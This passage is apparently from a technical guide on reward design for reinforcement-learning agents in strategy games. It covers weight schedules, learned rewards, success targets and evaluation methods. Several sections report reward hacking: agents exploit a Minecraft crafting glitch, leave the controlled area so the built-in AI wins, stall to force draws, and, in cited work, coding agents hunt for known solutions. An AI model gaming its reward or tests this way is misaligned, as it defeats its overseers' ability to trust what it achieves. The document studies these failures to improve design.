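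Pang and colleagues' reward combined the result of the game, a time penalty, and intermediate rewards based on how many units and buildings the agent had. At low difficulty levels, the win/loss reward alone also gave good results. At level 7, the hardest at which the built-in opponent does not cheat, wins were rarer, and Pang and colleagues described the win/loss reward's performance as relatively poor.

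The two comparisons involve different opponents, so they can't be used to rank all three rewards. They do suggest that an intermediate reward can help an agent against one opponent and distract it against another. A designer should test the reward at the difficulty the agent will eventually face.

Pang and colleagues also tried a version that gave each policy a different part of the built-in score. The base policy was rewarded for the value of the agent's units and buildings, and the combat policy for the value of what it destroyed. Both policies still received a reward for the game's result and a time penalty. This version did only slightly worse than the best one, so parts of the score were useful when the agent also had a reason to fight and to finish the game.

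Designers could use the built-in score as a potential function alongside the win/loss reward. This would guide the agent's early economic decisions without making wealth more rewarding than winning.

### Signals without effects

Agents receive the microRTS rewards for issuing orders, so an agent could in principle collect reward by ordering attacks that are bound to miss. Leenders and colleagues report no agent that did so, and how often agents would learn to do this is unknown.

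A documented case comes from Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making tools. OpenAI researchers trained a network to imitate people in online videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it particular tasks. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent received a reward when a new item appeared in its inventory. But because of a glitch in the game, an item also appears if a player clicks on it in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, even though the player has not made the item and cannot use it.

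The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way. Without a real table, it could not make a wooden pickaxe, which it needed to reach the better tools that come later. The researchers suspect that this was the main reason the training failed. The reward measured a sign that normally accompanies a real table, but the agent could produce that sign without the table.

Another agent, which had learned from only the first few minutes of human games, did not develop the habit. People reliably make crafting tables and simple tools in those minutes. So imitating people can protect an agent from a misspecified reward, but only if the agent has learned the relevant step well enough to prefer it to the shortcut.

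Strategy-game designers can reduce this risk by rewarding a later event that depends on the real effect. For example, they can reward the agent for a barracks only when the barracks produces its first unit. The reward then comes later and is harder to find, so this change is most useful for steps the agent already performs regularly.

### Meeting a target without changing play

An intermediate reward can also fail without obvious signs, by rewarding what the agent would have done anyway. In Leenders and colleagues' microRTS system, two commands, to attack and to harass the enemy with workers, had no measurable effect on play in tests of the finished agent. Both had appeared to work during training, when the agent met the conditions for success 79% of the time, against a target of 80%.

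Leenders and colleagues found three reasons for the discrepancy:

- **The software gave the command when it was easy to fulfil.** It issued the attack command only once the agent had an army. In prepared positions with six units, the agent met the condition in all eight trials, but its army advanced just as far under the other commands. In real games against CoacAI, shortly after the opening, it failed in all eight.
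- **Normal play already met some conditions.** The agent satisfied the command to harass in 15 of 22 trials, although it sent no more workers forward than usual.
- **Commands without an effect became rare.** The part of the system that chooses commands had no reason to prefer them to the default. Near the end of training, the attack command appeared in only 3% of plans against CoacAI, so the software had few chances to notice the failure.

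Because the success rate was close to the target, the system did not give these commands more weight. Leenders and colleagues conclude that the software should measure success by comparing play from the same position with and without the command.

A reward that changes how an agent plays may be worse than one that has no effect. Leenders and colleagues started games against CoacAI from the same positions and ordered the agent to produce either light or heavy units. It won all eight games with light units and lost all eight with heavy ones. Against another bot, ObiBotKenobi, it won seven of seven games with light units but only one of eight with ranged units. The agent followed its orders perfectly in every case, so a designer who rewards a particular unit type should know which opponents that type is effective against.

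### Avoiding defeat instead of winning

When a draw gives a higher reward than a loss, an agent that cannot win has a reason to stall. Vinyals and colleagues saw this in their experiment with the win/loss reward. Their agents played as the Terrans, a faction whose buildings can fly, and the most successful agent lifted its buildings out of the enemy's reach. The opponent then had difficulty destroying them all within the 30-minute limit, so many certain losses became draws.

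The reward was reasonable, but an agent that has learned to prevent defeat may stop visiting positions in which it could learn to win. A large enough timeout penalty, like the one in *Two-Bridge*, makes playing only to avoid defeat less rewarding.

In a simpler case, researchers at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space that at first had no boundaries. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran away forever. The researchers then enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it.

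In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded agents in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents discovered a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running. Nothing happened to the plane there, so it survived without shooting. The simulated boat described earlier, which saved energy by waiting beside its own flag, was passive for a similar reason.

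Penalties for losing units may also make an agent passive, but the evidence from full strategy games is indirect. The StarCraft II agents that trained on the built-in score lost reward when units died, and most of them built no army. But they were also bad at tasks without that penalty, so the penalty may not have been the cause. A designer can test this by training otherwise identical agents with and without the penalty.

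### Gaps in the game software

A correct reward does not help if the agent can earn it without playing the game. In the first experiments with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the researchers used no intermediate rewards, and training seemed to be working because the agents' results improved steadily. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that when his team watched the games, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the research software controlled them. StarCraft II's own computer player then took over the units and won the battles.

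The researchers changed the software so that the built-in player could no longer step in, which removed the shortcut completely. Penalising the agents for leaving the area would only have discouraged them from using it, and would have added another weight to choose.

Preventing one unintended strategy may not prevent others. After the hide-and-seek researchers enclosed the arena, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. The hiders learned to force ramps through the outer walls at a certain angle so that the seekers could not use them. Neither strategy required a fault in the reward, which was still for hiding or finding.

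These cases limit what a designer gains by rewarding only the result. The win/loss reward prevents an agent from preferring resources to victory, but it doesn't prevent the agent from winning in a way that makes the victory worthless. In a strategy game, for example, an agent might win because its opponent crashes, a unit becomes invulnerable at the edge of the map, or a scripted bot stops moving in an unusual position.

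### Stronger agents and misspecified rewards

A faulty reward may seem harmless until the agent becomes good enough to exploit it. Pan and colleagues studied this with nine misspecified rewards in four simulations: road traffic, epidemic response, diabetes treatment, and Riverraid. They trained each agent on the faulty reward and then measured how well it did on the true objective.

They sorted the faults into three types. The last column counts the rewards for which the true objective suffered in their main comparison:

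| Type of fault | Meaning | Possible example in a strategy game | Harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The reward has the right terms with the wrong importance | A combat unit pays more than a win | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | The reward uses a different quantity to stand for the goal | A score for wealth replaces winning | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | The reward measures only part of the time or space that matters | Economic growth counts only in the first five minutes | 1 of 1 |

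In these nine cases, measuring the wrong quantity was harmful more often than using the wrong weights, but nine cases are too few for a general rule. This pattern would fit the earlier point that a weight matters only if it changes which plan earns the most reward.

The main comparison varied the size of the neural networks. Larger networks generally collected more of the faulty reward and achieved less of the true objective. For four of the nine rewards, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size. One traffic simulation used the average speed of the cars as the reward, although the true objective included short journeys. Small networks let the car they controlled merge onto the motorway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road, which raised the average speed but meant that the car's passengers never arrived.

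Longer training could have a similar effect. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true objective at first improved along with the faulty reward but declined as training continued, so a designer who had stopped early would have seen only the improvement.

A strong correlation between the reward and the true objective did little to prevent exploitation. In most of the simulations, games that earned more of the faulty reward also tended to do better on the true objective, even when the fully trained agent exploited the difference between the two. StarCraft II's built-in score is also somewhat correlated with winning, but a correlation in ordinary games does not show what happens when an agent tries to maximize the score.

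Greater ability did not always cause harm. When Pan and colleagues rewarded Riverraid agents for surviving without shooting, larger networks usually flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their normal game score also rose. None of the four simulations was a strategy game, and the size at which behaviour changes probably differs between games. A reward that worked for a small agent therefore needs new tests when the designer enlarges the network or trains it for longer.

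*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) distinguishes six categories of reward hacking, two of which involve tampering with the reward mechanism or with the agent's own processing of rewards. The agents in the strategy-game cases above instead collected rewards through moves that the game allowed, or left the area that the research software controlled.

Dharna and colleagues argue that broad knowledge of human behaviour does not stop an agent from exploiting a reward and can give it more ways to do so. The Minecraft agent had learned from a huge collection of human games and still took the shortcut. In coding, where hidden tests determine the reward, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) investigates agents that search their environment for the known solution instead of working it out. Collections of striking cases like these show that a failure is possible,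 but not how common it is.

Researchers have found most such failures by accident, after training agents for other purposes. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) instead builds a known gap between the reward and the true objective into a small simulated world to measure exactly how much a remedy helps. A strategy-game designer could do the same by giving microRTS agents a deliberately flawed reward, such as a bonus for damage that the enemy can repair, and counting the training runs in which agents learn to exploit it.

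## Adjusting the weights during training

An untrained agent needs frequent rewards for small steps, but the same rewards can later teach it to hoard resources or put off winning. Some designers therefore change the weights as the agent improves, either on a schedule set by hand or with an algorithm that reacts to the agent's results.

### Sharing rewards within a team

OpenAI Five's reward schedule changes who receives a reward. Berner and colleagues mix each hero's own reward with the team's average, in a proportion called team spirit, τ:

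r_i = (1 − τ)·ρ_i + τ·ρ̄

Here ρ_i is the reward that hero i earned, ρ̄ is the average over its team, and r_i is the reward it receives. Take a team of two heroes, in which the first gains 100 gold, worth 0.6, and the second gains nothing. The average is 0.3:

| Team spirit | First hero receives | Second hero receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The total is always 0.6, but team spirit affects whether a hero will give something up for a teammate. Suppose the first hero could leave the gold to the second, who would get 200 from the same opportunity. The first hero receives 0.6 − 0.3τ if it takes the gold and 0.6τ if it leaves it. Leaving it is better for the team, but gives the first hero a higher reward only when τ is above 2/3.

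The designers ultimately want τ to be 1, because only the team's success matters. They start lower because sharing makes it harder to tell whose action earned a reward. With five heroes and τ at 1, a hero receives a fifth of the reward for its own last hit, mixed with a fifth of its four teammates' rewards. If the five heroes' rewards vary equally and independently, a hero needs five times as much experience to detect the effect of its own action as it would with τ at 0. It needs about 1.8 times as much with τ at 0.8, and only 2.5% more with τ at 0.3, which still introduces some cooperation.

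In the version that beat the world champions, team spirit started at 0.3 and ended at 1. For the second agent, which later surpassed that version, the designers kept team spirit at 0.3 for 13 days and then raised it to 0.8 over one or two days. They had planned to raise it to 1, but the agent reached the champion version's level first.

Berner and colleagues also compared fixed values of team spirit in short training runs. A value of 0 was best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and runs with 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest. These runs support starting low, but they ended too early to test the designers' expectation that 1 is best later.

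Raising team spirit also changes the balance between terms, because a hero keeps less of the reward for its own gold but the same reward for a win. Without sharing, a hero gets the same reward from 833 of its own gold as from a win. That amount rises to about 1,100 when τ is 0.3 and to the 4,170 calculated earlier when τ is 1.

The timing of the schedule can also matter for other parts of the game. Divine Rapier is a valuable item that a hero drops on death, and either team can then pick it up. In the original run, the designers added it after team spirit had reached 1, and saw no harm. In the second run it was available earlier, and the agent's reward and rating fell as the agent began to use it. With the item banned, the rating kept improving. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too variable for the critic to predict.

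The designers also tried choosing team spirit at random for each game and giving the agent the value, hoping it would explore both selfish and selfless play. This didn't seem to help, so they soon stopped, but the 128 network parameters that had encoded the value stayed in place. A team member later found that with these parameters set to zero, the agent won about 55% of games against the unchanged version and earned about the same composite reward. The designers believe that training had missed this improvement because it brought no extra reward.

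### Handing over from intermediate rewards to winning

The more common schedule starts with intermediate rewards and ends with the result of the game. Goodfriend trained RAISocketAI, the 2023 microRTS competition winner, this way. Its network has three critics, each of which predicts the return from a different reward. The first is a composite reward like that of Gym-μRTS, the second is the win/loss reward, and the third is the difference between the two sides' units, valued by cost. The software calculates an advantage from each critic, multiplies it by a weight and adds the three together:

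| Training steps | Composite reward | Win/loss reward | Difference in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–90 million | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 150–180 million | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 240–300 million | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Between these phases, the weights change in a straight line.

Separate critics make such a change easier. Suppose an agent can expect another 30 from the composite reward and 0.5 from the result. If we ignore the third reward, a single critic would have to predict about 24 with the first set of weights and 0.25 with the second. While it adjusted to the falling weights, its predictions would be too high, and ordinary actions would seem worse than they were. With separate critics, the correct predictions don't depend on the weights. The win/loss critic also trains from the beginning, so it has trained for 90 million steps before the weight on its reward starts to rise.

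Each critic can also have its own discount factor. Goodfriend used 0.99 for the composite reward and 0.999 for the other two. Raising a single shared discount factor makes both a distant win and a long stream of income more valuable. In the earlier example of a rush and a long draw, giving up the income to attack was worthwhile only if the win was less than 44 steps away. If income has a discount factor of 0.99 and the win 0.999, and both advantages count equally, that limit rises to about 440 steps.

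After the 300 million steps, RAISocketAI won 91% of its games against the pool of bots used to test Gym-μRTS, but only 20% against CoacAI. Goodfriend trained it further against CoacAI and Mayari, the 2021 competition winner, mostly on the win/loss reward. It ended up winning 98% of its games against the pool, including about 90% against each of those two. In the competition, it won 72% of its games, more than any other submission.

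The weights moved in both directions. To adapt the agent to a new map, Goodfriend started with the win/loss reward, brought back the composite reward at a weight of 0.4 for 30 million steps, and then removed it again. On a 32-by-32 map with distant resources, the win rate rose from below 10% to over 90%. Training on the map with any reward might have produced much of that gain, because the agent had never trained on it before.

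Goodfriend did not train a version with constant weights for comparison, so the results don't show how much the schedule contributed. A follow-up agent used no schedule. It first imitated scripted bots and then trained on the win/loss reward alone. It matched RAISocketAI's 88% win rate in a test against four bots on eight maps. Imitation replaced the schedule but did not save computing time, since the follow-up agent needed about 72 days on one GPU and RAISocketAI needed 70.

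Neither approach worked on the largest map, where RAISocketAI could beat only the worker-rush bot. Goodfriend observes that rushing is strong on all the other maps, while building up an army before attacking seems to work better on this one. The follow-up agent's games there lasted about 3,500 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.999, a win that far away is worth 3% of its full value. The follow-up agent's final training on this map used 0.99983, which raises that value to 55%, but the agent still won none of its games against CoacAI and 5% of those against Mayari.

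### The same handover in Lux

Designers of Lux agents used similar schedules. According to Goodfriend, the program that won the first season of the competition trained with intermediate rewards on a small map and then with the win/loss reward on larger ones. Chen and colleagues later used this program as their opponent.

In Lux AI Season 2, players run factories and robots, and whoever has grown more lichen when the game ends wins. *Lux AI Season 2 Training* (2023) describes an entry whose reward changed linearly over 20 million steps. At first the agent received rewards for producing ice, water, ore and metal, and a penalty for losing factories. By the end of training, it received rewards for the game result and for growing lichen. Because lichen decides the winner, rewarding its growth conflicts with winning much less than rewarding ore would.

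A designer who uses a schedule still has to choose the weights. *Lux S2*, a change log for training code shared between Lux and microRTS, records a series of manual edits. One doubled the reward for metal and ore and halved the one for water and ice. Another removed the reward for generating power and added one for building robots.

The best evidence for moving from intermediate rewards to rewards for the final outcome is still the earlier comparison by Chen and colleagues, in which agents that made the change won far more often than agents that kept the intermediate rewards. But the change does not guarantee a winning agent; hand-written programs won the second Lux season.

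### When a gradual change takes effect

Weights that fall steadily can still produce a sudden change of strategy, and it may come late. In the example with the Gym-μRTS weights, the rush earns 20 from intermediate terms and 10 for winning, while the long draw earns 128.4 from intermediate terms. If the designer multiplies all intermediate weights by a factor α, the rush pays more when

10 + 20α > 128.4α, or α < 0.092

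If α falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 60 million steps, the long draw remains the better plan for the first 54.5 million. A designer who checks the agent's play halfway through will see no progress towards winning and may wrongly conclude that the handover has failed. If α instead halves every 10 million steps, the long draw stops being the better plan after about 34 million.

After the switch, the agent also needs time to learn the new plan and enough randomness in its play to try it. PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. In RAISocketAI's schedule, this bonus stays at full strength until the weight on the composite reward has been zero for 30 million steps, then starts to fall. The reward weights stay at their final values for the last 60 million steps.

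According to Bahrpeyma, it is an open question how fast a reward can change without destabilising the agent. Potential-based terms carry less risk because they don't change the best strategy, whatever their size. Huang and Ontañón tested action guidance, which fades out a second agent's share of the moves instead of a reward weight.

### Letting evolution set the weights

People decided how the weights should change in these schedules, but Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) used evolution in *Human-Level Performance in 3D Multiplayer Games with Population-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents played capture the flag in a first-person shooter, where each team tries to carry the other team's flag to its own base. The game registers events such as picking up a flag, capturing it or tagging an opponent.

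Each agent in a population of 30 had its own reward weights for these events and learned to maximise the resulting internal reward. From time to time, the training program compared how often the agents won. It then replaced a weak agent's network and reward weights with copies from a stronger agent, making small random changes to the reward weights.

Each agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the composite reward, while selection favours agents that win. Weights that bring an agent a lot of reward but few wins therefore tend to disappear. Selection can remove bad weights this way, but it can't add a reward for an event that the designers left off the list.

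The trained agents won more often than strong human players. However, evolution also adjusted other settings, such as the learning rate, so the result can't be credited to the evolved rewards alone. Capture the flag also has no economy. In a strategy game, the long delay between an investment and its benefit would make weights harder to compare. Each comparison also takes many games, about 400 to distinguish a win rate of 55% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence.

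### Learning the reward itself

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, trained a second network to produce the entire intermediate reward. Their software stores segments of play, each 16 steps long, and compares pairs of them by the original reward. The reward network learns to give the better segment a higher total. If it gives two segments totals of R_A and R_B, its estimate of the probability that A is better is

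P(A better than B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Totals of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, give a probability of about 57%. If A actually earned more, training raises this probability. The agents then train on the learned reward and produce new segments, and the cycle repeats.

Abboud and Gal prove that the set of Nash equilibria stays the same if the learned reward ranks all possible games in the same order as the original. The proof assumes that nothing in the game happens by chance, which is a serious restriction. Suppose the original reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the learned reward keeps that order but gives totals of 5, 0 and −1. An attack that wins 40% of the time and otherwise loses is worth −0.2 under the original reward and 1.4 under the learned one, so an agent trained on the learned reward would choose the attack over a certain draw.

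The method also learns the ranking only approximately. Abboud and Gal tested it on a navigation task in which up to 32 agents cross a grid with obstacles to reach their goals without blocking each other. The agents received their accumulated original rewards every 20 steps. Over ten runs per setting, the learned reward usually led to better results than either no extra reward or a potential based on distance, especially with many agents. The learned reward brought no advantage when agents received the original reward at every step.

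A strategy game with only a win/loss reward would be much harder. In a game of 2,000 steps, fewer than 1% of 16-step segments would include the result, and the rest would all tie at zero. The segments would have to be far longer, which would again make it hard to tell which moves mattered.

Learned rewards can also reinforce bad habits. Some agents moved back and forth to collect a small reward on every other step. The reward network was then trained mostly on this kind of play, with few examples that could teach it the value of anything else. Encouraging the agents more strongly to explore reduced the problem.

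Bahrpeyma's survey also covers rewards that designers create with language models and similar systems. A reward formula written by a language model can contain the same overlaps and repeatable sequences as one written by a person, so it needs the same checks.

### Setting success targets instead of weights

Leenders and colleagues let the designer specify how often the agent should obey a command, and an algorithm adjusts the weight needed to get there. At any moment, their microRTS agent has four commands, one each for its economy, type of army, army position and workers. There are 16 commands and 192 possible combinations. Each command has an exact test of success and a deadline, for example:

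| Command | Success | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Grow the economy | At least one more living worker than at the start | 300 ticks |
| Build a second barracks | A base and at least two barracks standing | 1,200 ticks |
| Attack | Army in an attacking position for at least half of the time measured | 600 ticks |

The designers want the agent to play as well as possible while meeting a target for every command:

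maximise J(θ) subject to p_c(θ) ≥ q_c for every command c

Here θ denotes the parameters of the policy network, and J is the expected return from the composite game reward. The success rate of command c is p_c, and its target is q_c, which is 0.8 for all 16 commands.

A standard mathematical technique turns these conditions into adjustable penalties:

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) + Σ_c λ_c·(p_c(θ) − q_c), with λ_c ≥ 0

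The number λ_c is called a multiplier. If a command succeeds less often than its target, the expression in brackets is negative, and a larger multiplier makes the shortfall more costly. After each batch of play, the software counts the successes (S), failures (F) and timeouts (T) of each command and makes three calculations:

p̂_c = S / (S + F + T)

p̄_c ← 0.9·p̄_c + 0.1·p̂_c

λ_c ← λ_c + 0.01·(0.8 − p̄_c), kept between 0.05 and 1

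The second line smooths the success rate, because one batch may contain only a few attempts. If the smoothed rate is 0.5 and the agent succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts in the next batch, the rate rises to 0.52 and the multiplier by 0.0028. All multipliers start at 0.3, and one whose success rate stayed at 0.4 would reach the maximum after 175 of the training run's roughly 8,370 updates. The multiplier falls once the rate passes 0.8, whereas a fixed bonus would keep the same weight after the agent had learned the behaviour.

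Two rules protect against bad updates. A multiplier doesn't change if the batch contains fewer than five outcomes for its command. If a command's success rate stays below its target for 100 updates with no real progress, and its multiplier is close to the maximum, the software lowers the multiplier to 0.05 until the success rate improves. Otherwise, a command that the agent can't yet carry out could distract it from learning to win.

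PPO uses the sum of separately normalised advantages introduced earlier. It does not maximise L directly, because success rates are only known after many attempts. The multipliers set how much each of the four current commands counts in the sum. Suppose producing a heavy unit has an advantage of −2 for the game and +6 for obeying the army command. If the averages in the batch are zero and the standard deviations are 4 and 12, the normalised advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. With a multiplier of 0.47, the total is about −0.27, so PPO makes producing the unit less likely. With a multiplier of 1, the two advantages cancel. As in RAISocketAI, the critics learn from unweighted rewards, so changing a multiplier doesn't disturb their predictions.

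By the end of training, all success rates were between 0.75 and 1. The multipliers ranged from 0.05 for building a second barracks to 0.83 for producing light units, so the commands needed very different weights.

The method does not remove all hand-picked weights. The advantages for obeying come from rewards that the designers wrote for each command. The penalty is 8 for a timeout but only 6 for an explicit failure, so an agent about to miss a deadline may lose less by explicitly failing the command. Adjusting weights toward a target success rate also can't correct a bad test for success. In Leenders and colleagues' intervention tests, two of the commands had no effect on play even though their success rates were close to the target.

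### Results against ordinary PPO

A second program, the strategist, chooses the commands. It keeps, and updates after every training game, a table of how often each combination has won against each type of opponent. During play, it estimates the type of opponent from what the agent has seen so far.

Leenders and colleagues compared this system with an ordinary PPO agent that had the same game reward, basic network, number of training steps and training opponents. They also tested the command-following agent with one fixed combination of commands for each opponent, which they had chosen in separate games. Each agent played 100 games against each of twelve opponents. The table shows win rates, leaving out draws, against the four strongest:

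| Opponent | Met in training | Ordinary PPO | Strategist chooses commands | Fixed commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | No | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TMA, 2024 competition winner | Yes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Published Gym-μRTS agent | Yes | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| ObiBotKenobi | No | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The first two agents each won at least 96% of games against the other eight opponents. When they played each other, the agent with the strategist won 97 of 100 games.

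Fixed commands did about as well as switching commands during play, so the improvement did not come from switching. The best single combination was growing the economy and producing light units, and choosing the best combination for each opponent brought no measurable gain in new games. In the 1,200 test games, the strategist never changed the command for the army's position and changed the command for workers in only four games.

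A better explanation, suggested by the agents' armies, is that training with commands gave the command-following agent practice with every type of army, and the results then showed which worked best. Against ObiBotKenobi and the Gym-μRTS agent, ordinary PPO produced mostly ranged units. When ordered to do the same, the command-following agent scored only 0.11 and 0.25 against them, but it scored 0.97 and 0.83 with light units. Against RAISocketAI and TMA, ordinary PPO produced fewer than two combat units per game and relied on its workers. This plan destroyed TMA's base by tick 425 in 99 of 100 games but lost 98 of 100 to RAISocketAI.

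But the researchers trained only one agent with each method. Another agent trained with ordinary PPO might have settled on light units and done much better against ObiBotKenobi. All the test games also took place on a single map, with the agent always on the same side.

The comparison doesn't test the adjustable multipliers separately either. The ordinary agent received no commands, and it lacked the part of the network that the researchers trained directly to produce the requested units. Testing whether success targets are better than fixed weights would require a third agent with the same commands and network but constant multipliers.

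### What each method costs

Each method replaces some fixed weights with other choices:

| Method | Extra cost | What the designer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Team spirit | Almost none | Starting and final values, and when to move between them |
| Handover with separate critics | A small addition to the network for each critic | Weights and length of each phase, and a discount factor for each reward |
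| Evolved weights | A whole population of agents, and many games to compare them | Events that can earn reward, size of the random changes, and rule for replacing weak agents |
| Learned reward | A second network and a store of past play | Length of the segments, scale of the learned reward, and amount of exploration |
| Success targets | About 180 hours of training instead of 120 | A test, deadline and target for each command, and limits and step size for the multipliers |

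The training times for success targets are rough because both agents shared a computer with other work. Writing and checking 16 success tests may well take longer than the extra training.

For most projects, shifting weight to the win/loss reward during training is the easiest method to try first, though even that may be unnecessary. Straka and colleagues dropped potential-based rewards, and their agent still reached first place on the public Generals.io leaderboard.

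Berner and colleagues gave OpenAI Five control of new actions gradually, and the same procedure would suit changes to reward weights. They introduced the new action in a small share of games and slowly raised that share to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, they went back and tried again more slowly. A designer who does this with weights should judge each step by the win rate against fixed opponents, not by the average reward, which falls when the weights are lowered even if the agent plays exactly as before.

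## Testing whether the reward produced the intended play

A rising average reward shows only that the agent is getting better at earning that reward. To find out whether it also plays as intended, the designer needs other measurements, most of which take little time compared with training. Leenders and colleagues trained their main microRTS agent for about 180 hours. Comparing it with an ordinary agent took about 3.5 hours of games, and testing whether it responded to commands took less than an hour.

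### Log every term separately

The software should record each term's total for every game, along with the result. Costa-huang's public log of a microRTS training run has one column for the total reward and one each for attacking, approaching the enemy base, constructing buildings, producing combat units, producing workers and gathering resources. If the total doubles but only the resource-gathering column has risen, the agent has only improved at harvesting. Raw counts are also worth logging because they stay comparable when the designer changes a weight.

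The log doesn't show which terms affect the agent's decisions, because even a large term doesn't influence a choice if its value is the same for every option.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues introduced a way to measure this in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). Their critic makes a separate prediction for each reward term. They define a term's influence as how much the next adjustment to the agent's action would change if the agent ignored that term. In Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, the guidance terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence until the end of training, which the researchers took as a possible sign that the agent relied on them too much. Several other terms never had much influence and may have been unnecessary.

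Researchers tested a walking robot on an obstacle course. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot stood still in many episodes. When the penalty's weight started at 0.01 and rose gradually to 1, the robot made more progress early on. A strategy-game agent could avoid battles for the same reason if it incurs penalties for losing units long before its first win.

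Influence describes only the current policy, so the designer can't use it to predict what the agent would learn with other weights. It also requires a critic that scores individual actions, whereas PPO's critic usually scores only positions. If a PPO agent has a separate critic for each reward, as RAISocketAI does, the designer can compare how widely each reward's weighted advantages vary. A reward whose weighted advantages are all close to zero has little effect on the policy at that moment.

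### Plot the composite return beside the win rate

In their Gym-μRTS experiments, Huang and colleagues ran each version of the agent with four seeds and recorded both the composite return and the win/loss return. In almost all experiments, the composite return differed little between seeds, but the win/loss return could differ drastically. Plotting only the composite return would have made the runs look equally good. They warn in their online account that reproducing their best agent may therefore take several runs.

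The Gym-μRTS weights make such a gap easy to miss. Suppose two agents each collect 120 per game from intermediate terms, and one wins 60% of its games while the other wins 40%, with no draws. The reward of 10 for a win and −10 for a loss adds 10 · (0.6 − 0.4) = 2 to the first agent's average and subtracts 2 from the second's. Their composite returns are 122 and 118, a difference of about 3% that random variation could easily hide.

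The agent that ordered all its units at once also earned a far higher composite return than the agent that ordered one unit at a time, but their win/loss returns were similar. Huang and colleagues found that the first agent built more barracks, produced more combat units and harvested more effectively. It learned to harvest with three workers, which they had not seen any existing bot do. Its larger economy greatly increased its reward but won it few extra games. The researchers suspect that the difference between the agents came from giving one reward for the whole set of orders instead of crediting each order separately.

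The two curves also help distinguish an agent that learned nothing from one that earned high reward without completing the task. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counted both kinds of failure in reward functions that automated methods had written for 20 robot-hand tasks. With the Eureka method, 21.2% of the reward functions left both reward and success near zero, and 10.4% led to high reward while the task failed. With another method, URDP, the figures were 12.6% and 4.7%. Robot hands are not strategy games, but the counts suggest that a failed run often means the agent learned nothing, not that it found a loophole.

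A composite return that rises without wins does not always indicate a fault. The agent may still be learning to harvest and produce units, or the intermediate weights may be due to shrink further and still be too high for winning to be the better plan.

### Play opponents kept out of training

A high win rate in training can mean that the agent has learned to beat only the opponents it trained against. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes an agent for a two-player territory game that won 97–100% of its recent self-play games but only 12.6% of its final evaluation games, where random play would have won 50%. The cause was badly scaled inputs to the network, and an agent with the same reward and correctly scaled inputs won 77.1%.

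Huang and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. Agents that trained only against CoacAI often lost to the simple worker-rush bot. The researchers then used three other bots as opponents in 6 of the 24 parallel training games, which improved the results. A designer should keep some opponents out of training entirely, as Leenders and colleagues did with six of their twelve. The designer should also avoid using results against these opponents to choose the weights, because that would gradually fit the reward to them.

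A hundred different games measure a win rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points. But most microRTS bots always make the same move in the same position, so many of those games may be identical. Leenders and colleagues ran a bot tournament in which 191 of 520 pairings, counting each map and side separately, produced the same game every time. Their ordinary PPO agent won all 100 games against TMA, but only six distinct games occurred among them.

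The starting side can matter as much as the opponent. On one map, CoacAI lost all ten games to the worker-rush bot from one side and won all ten from the other. The designer should therefore vary the side and the starting position, and count how many of the games differ from one another.

### Measure how the agent plays

Win rates can't show whether an agent wins in the intended way. For that, the designer should write down some expectations before training, such as "six workers by tick 500 and a first attack between ticks 600 and 900", and compare them with recorded games. The following measurements cover most macro-strategies:

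| Measurement | What it helps to detect | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Game length, separately for wins, losses and draws | Rushing or stalling | Averaging quick wins with games that ran out of time |
| Workers alive at fixed times | Too small or too large an economy | Counting only workers produced, although many may have died |
| Share of each unit type among new units | A one-sided army | Including units that the player already had |
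| Time of the first barracks | Late military production | Leaving out games in which the agent never built one |
| Time of the first attack | A rush or a passive style | Ignoring attacks by workers |

Leenders and colleagues used similar measurements to compare their two agents, which built different armies, as described earlier. Against ObiBotKenobi, the ordinary agent usually built its first barracks at tick 360, compared with tick 300 for the command-following agent. The ordinary agent also trained about three more workers.

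The same data show why the definition of an attack matters. The researchers recorded when an agent first had at least two combat units in the enemy half. In at least 94 of 100 games against TMA, the ordinary agent never did. It looks passive by this measure, even though its workers rushed TMA's base. Recording when an agent first damaged an enemy building would have revealed the rush.

Measurements of the agent's play should not rely on the counters used to calculate the reward, because an error in a counter would then affect both. In later tests, Leenders and colleagues replaced their unreliable count of living units with the identification numbers that the game assigns to new units.

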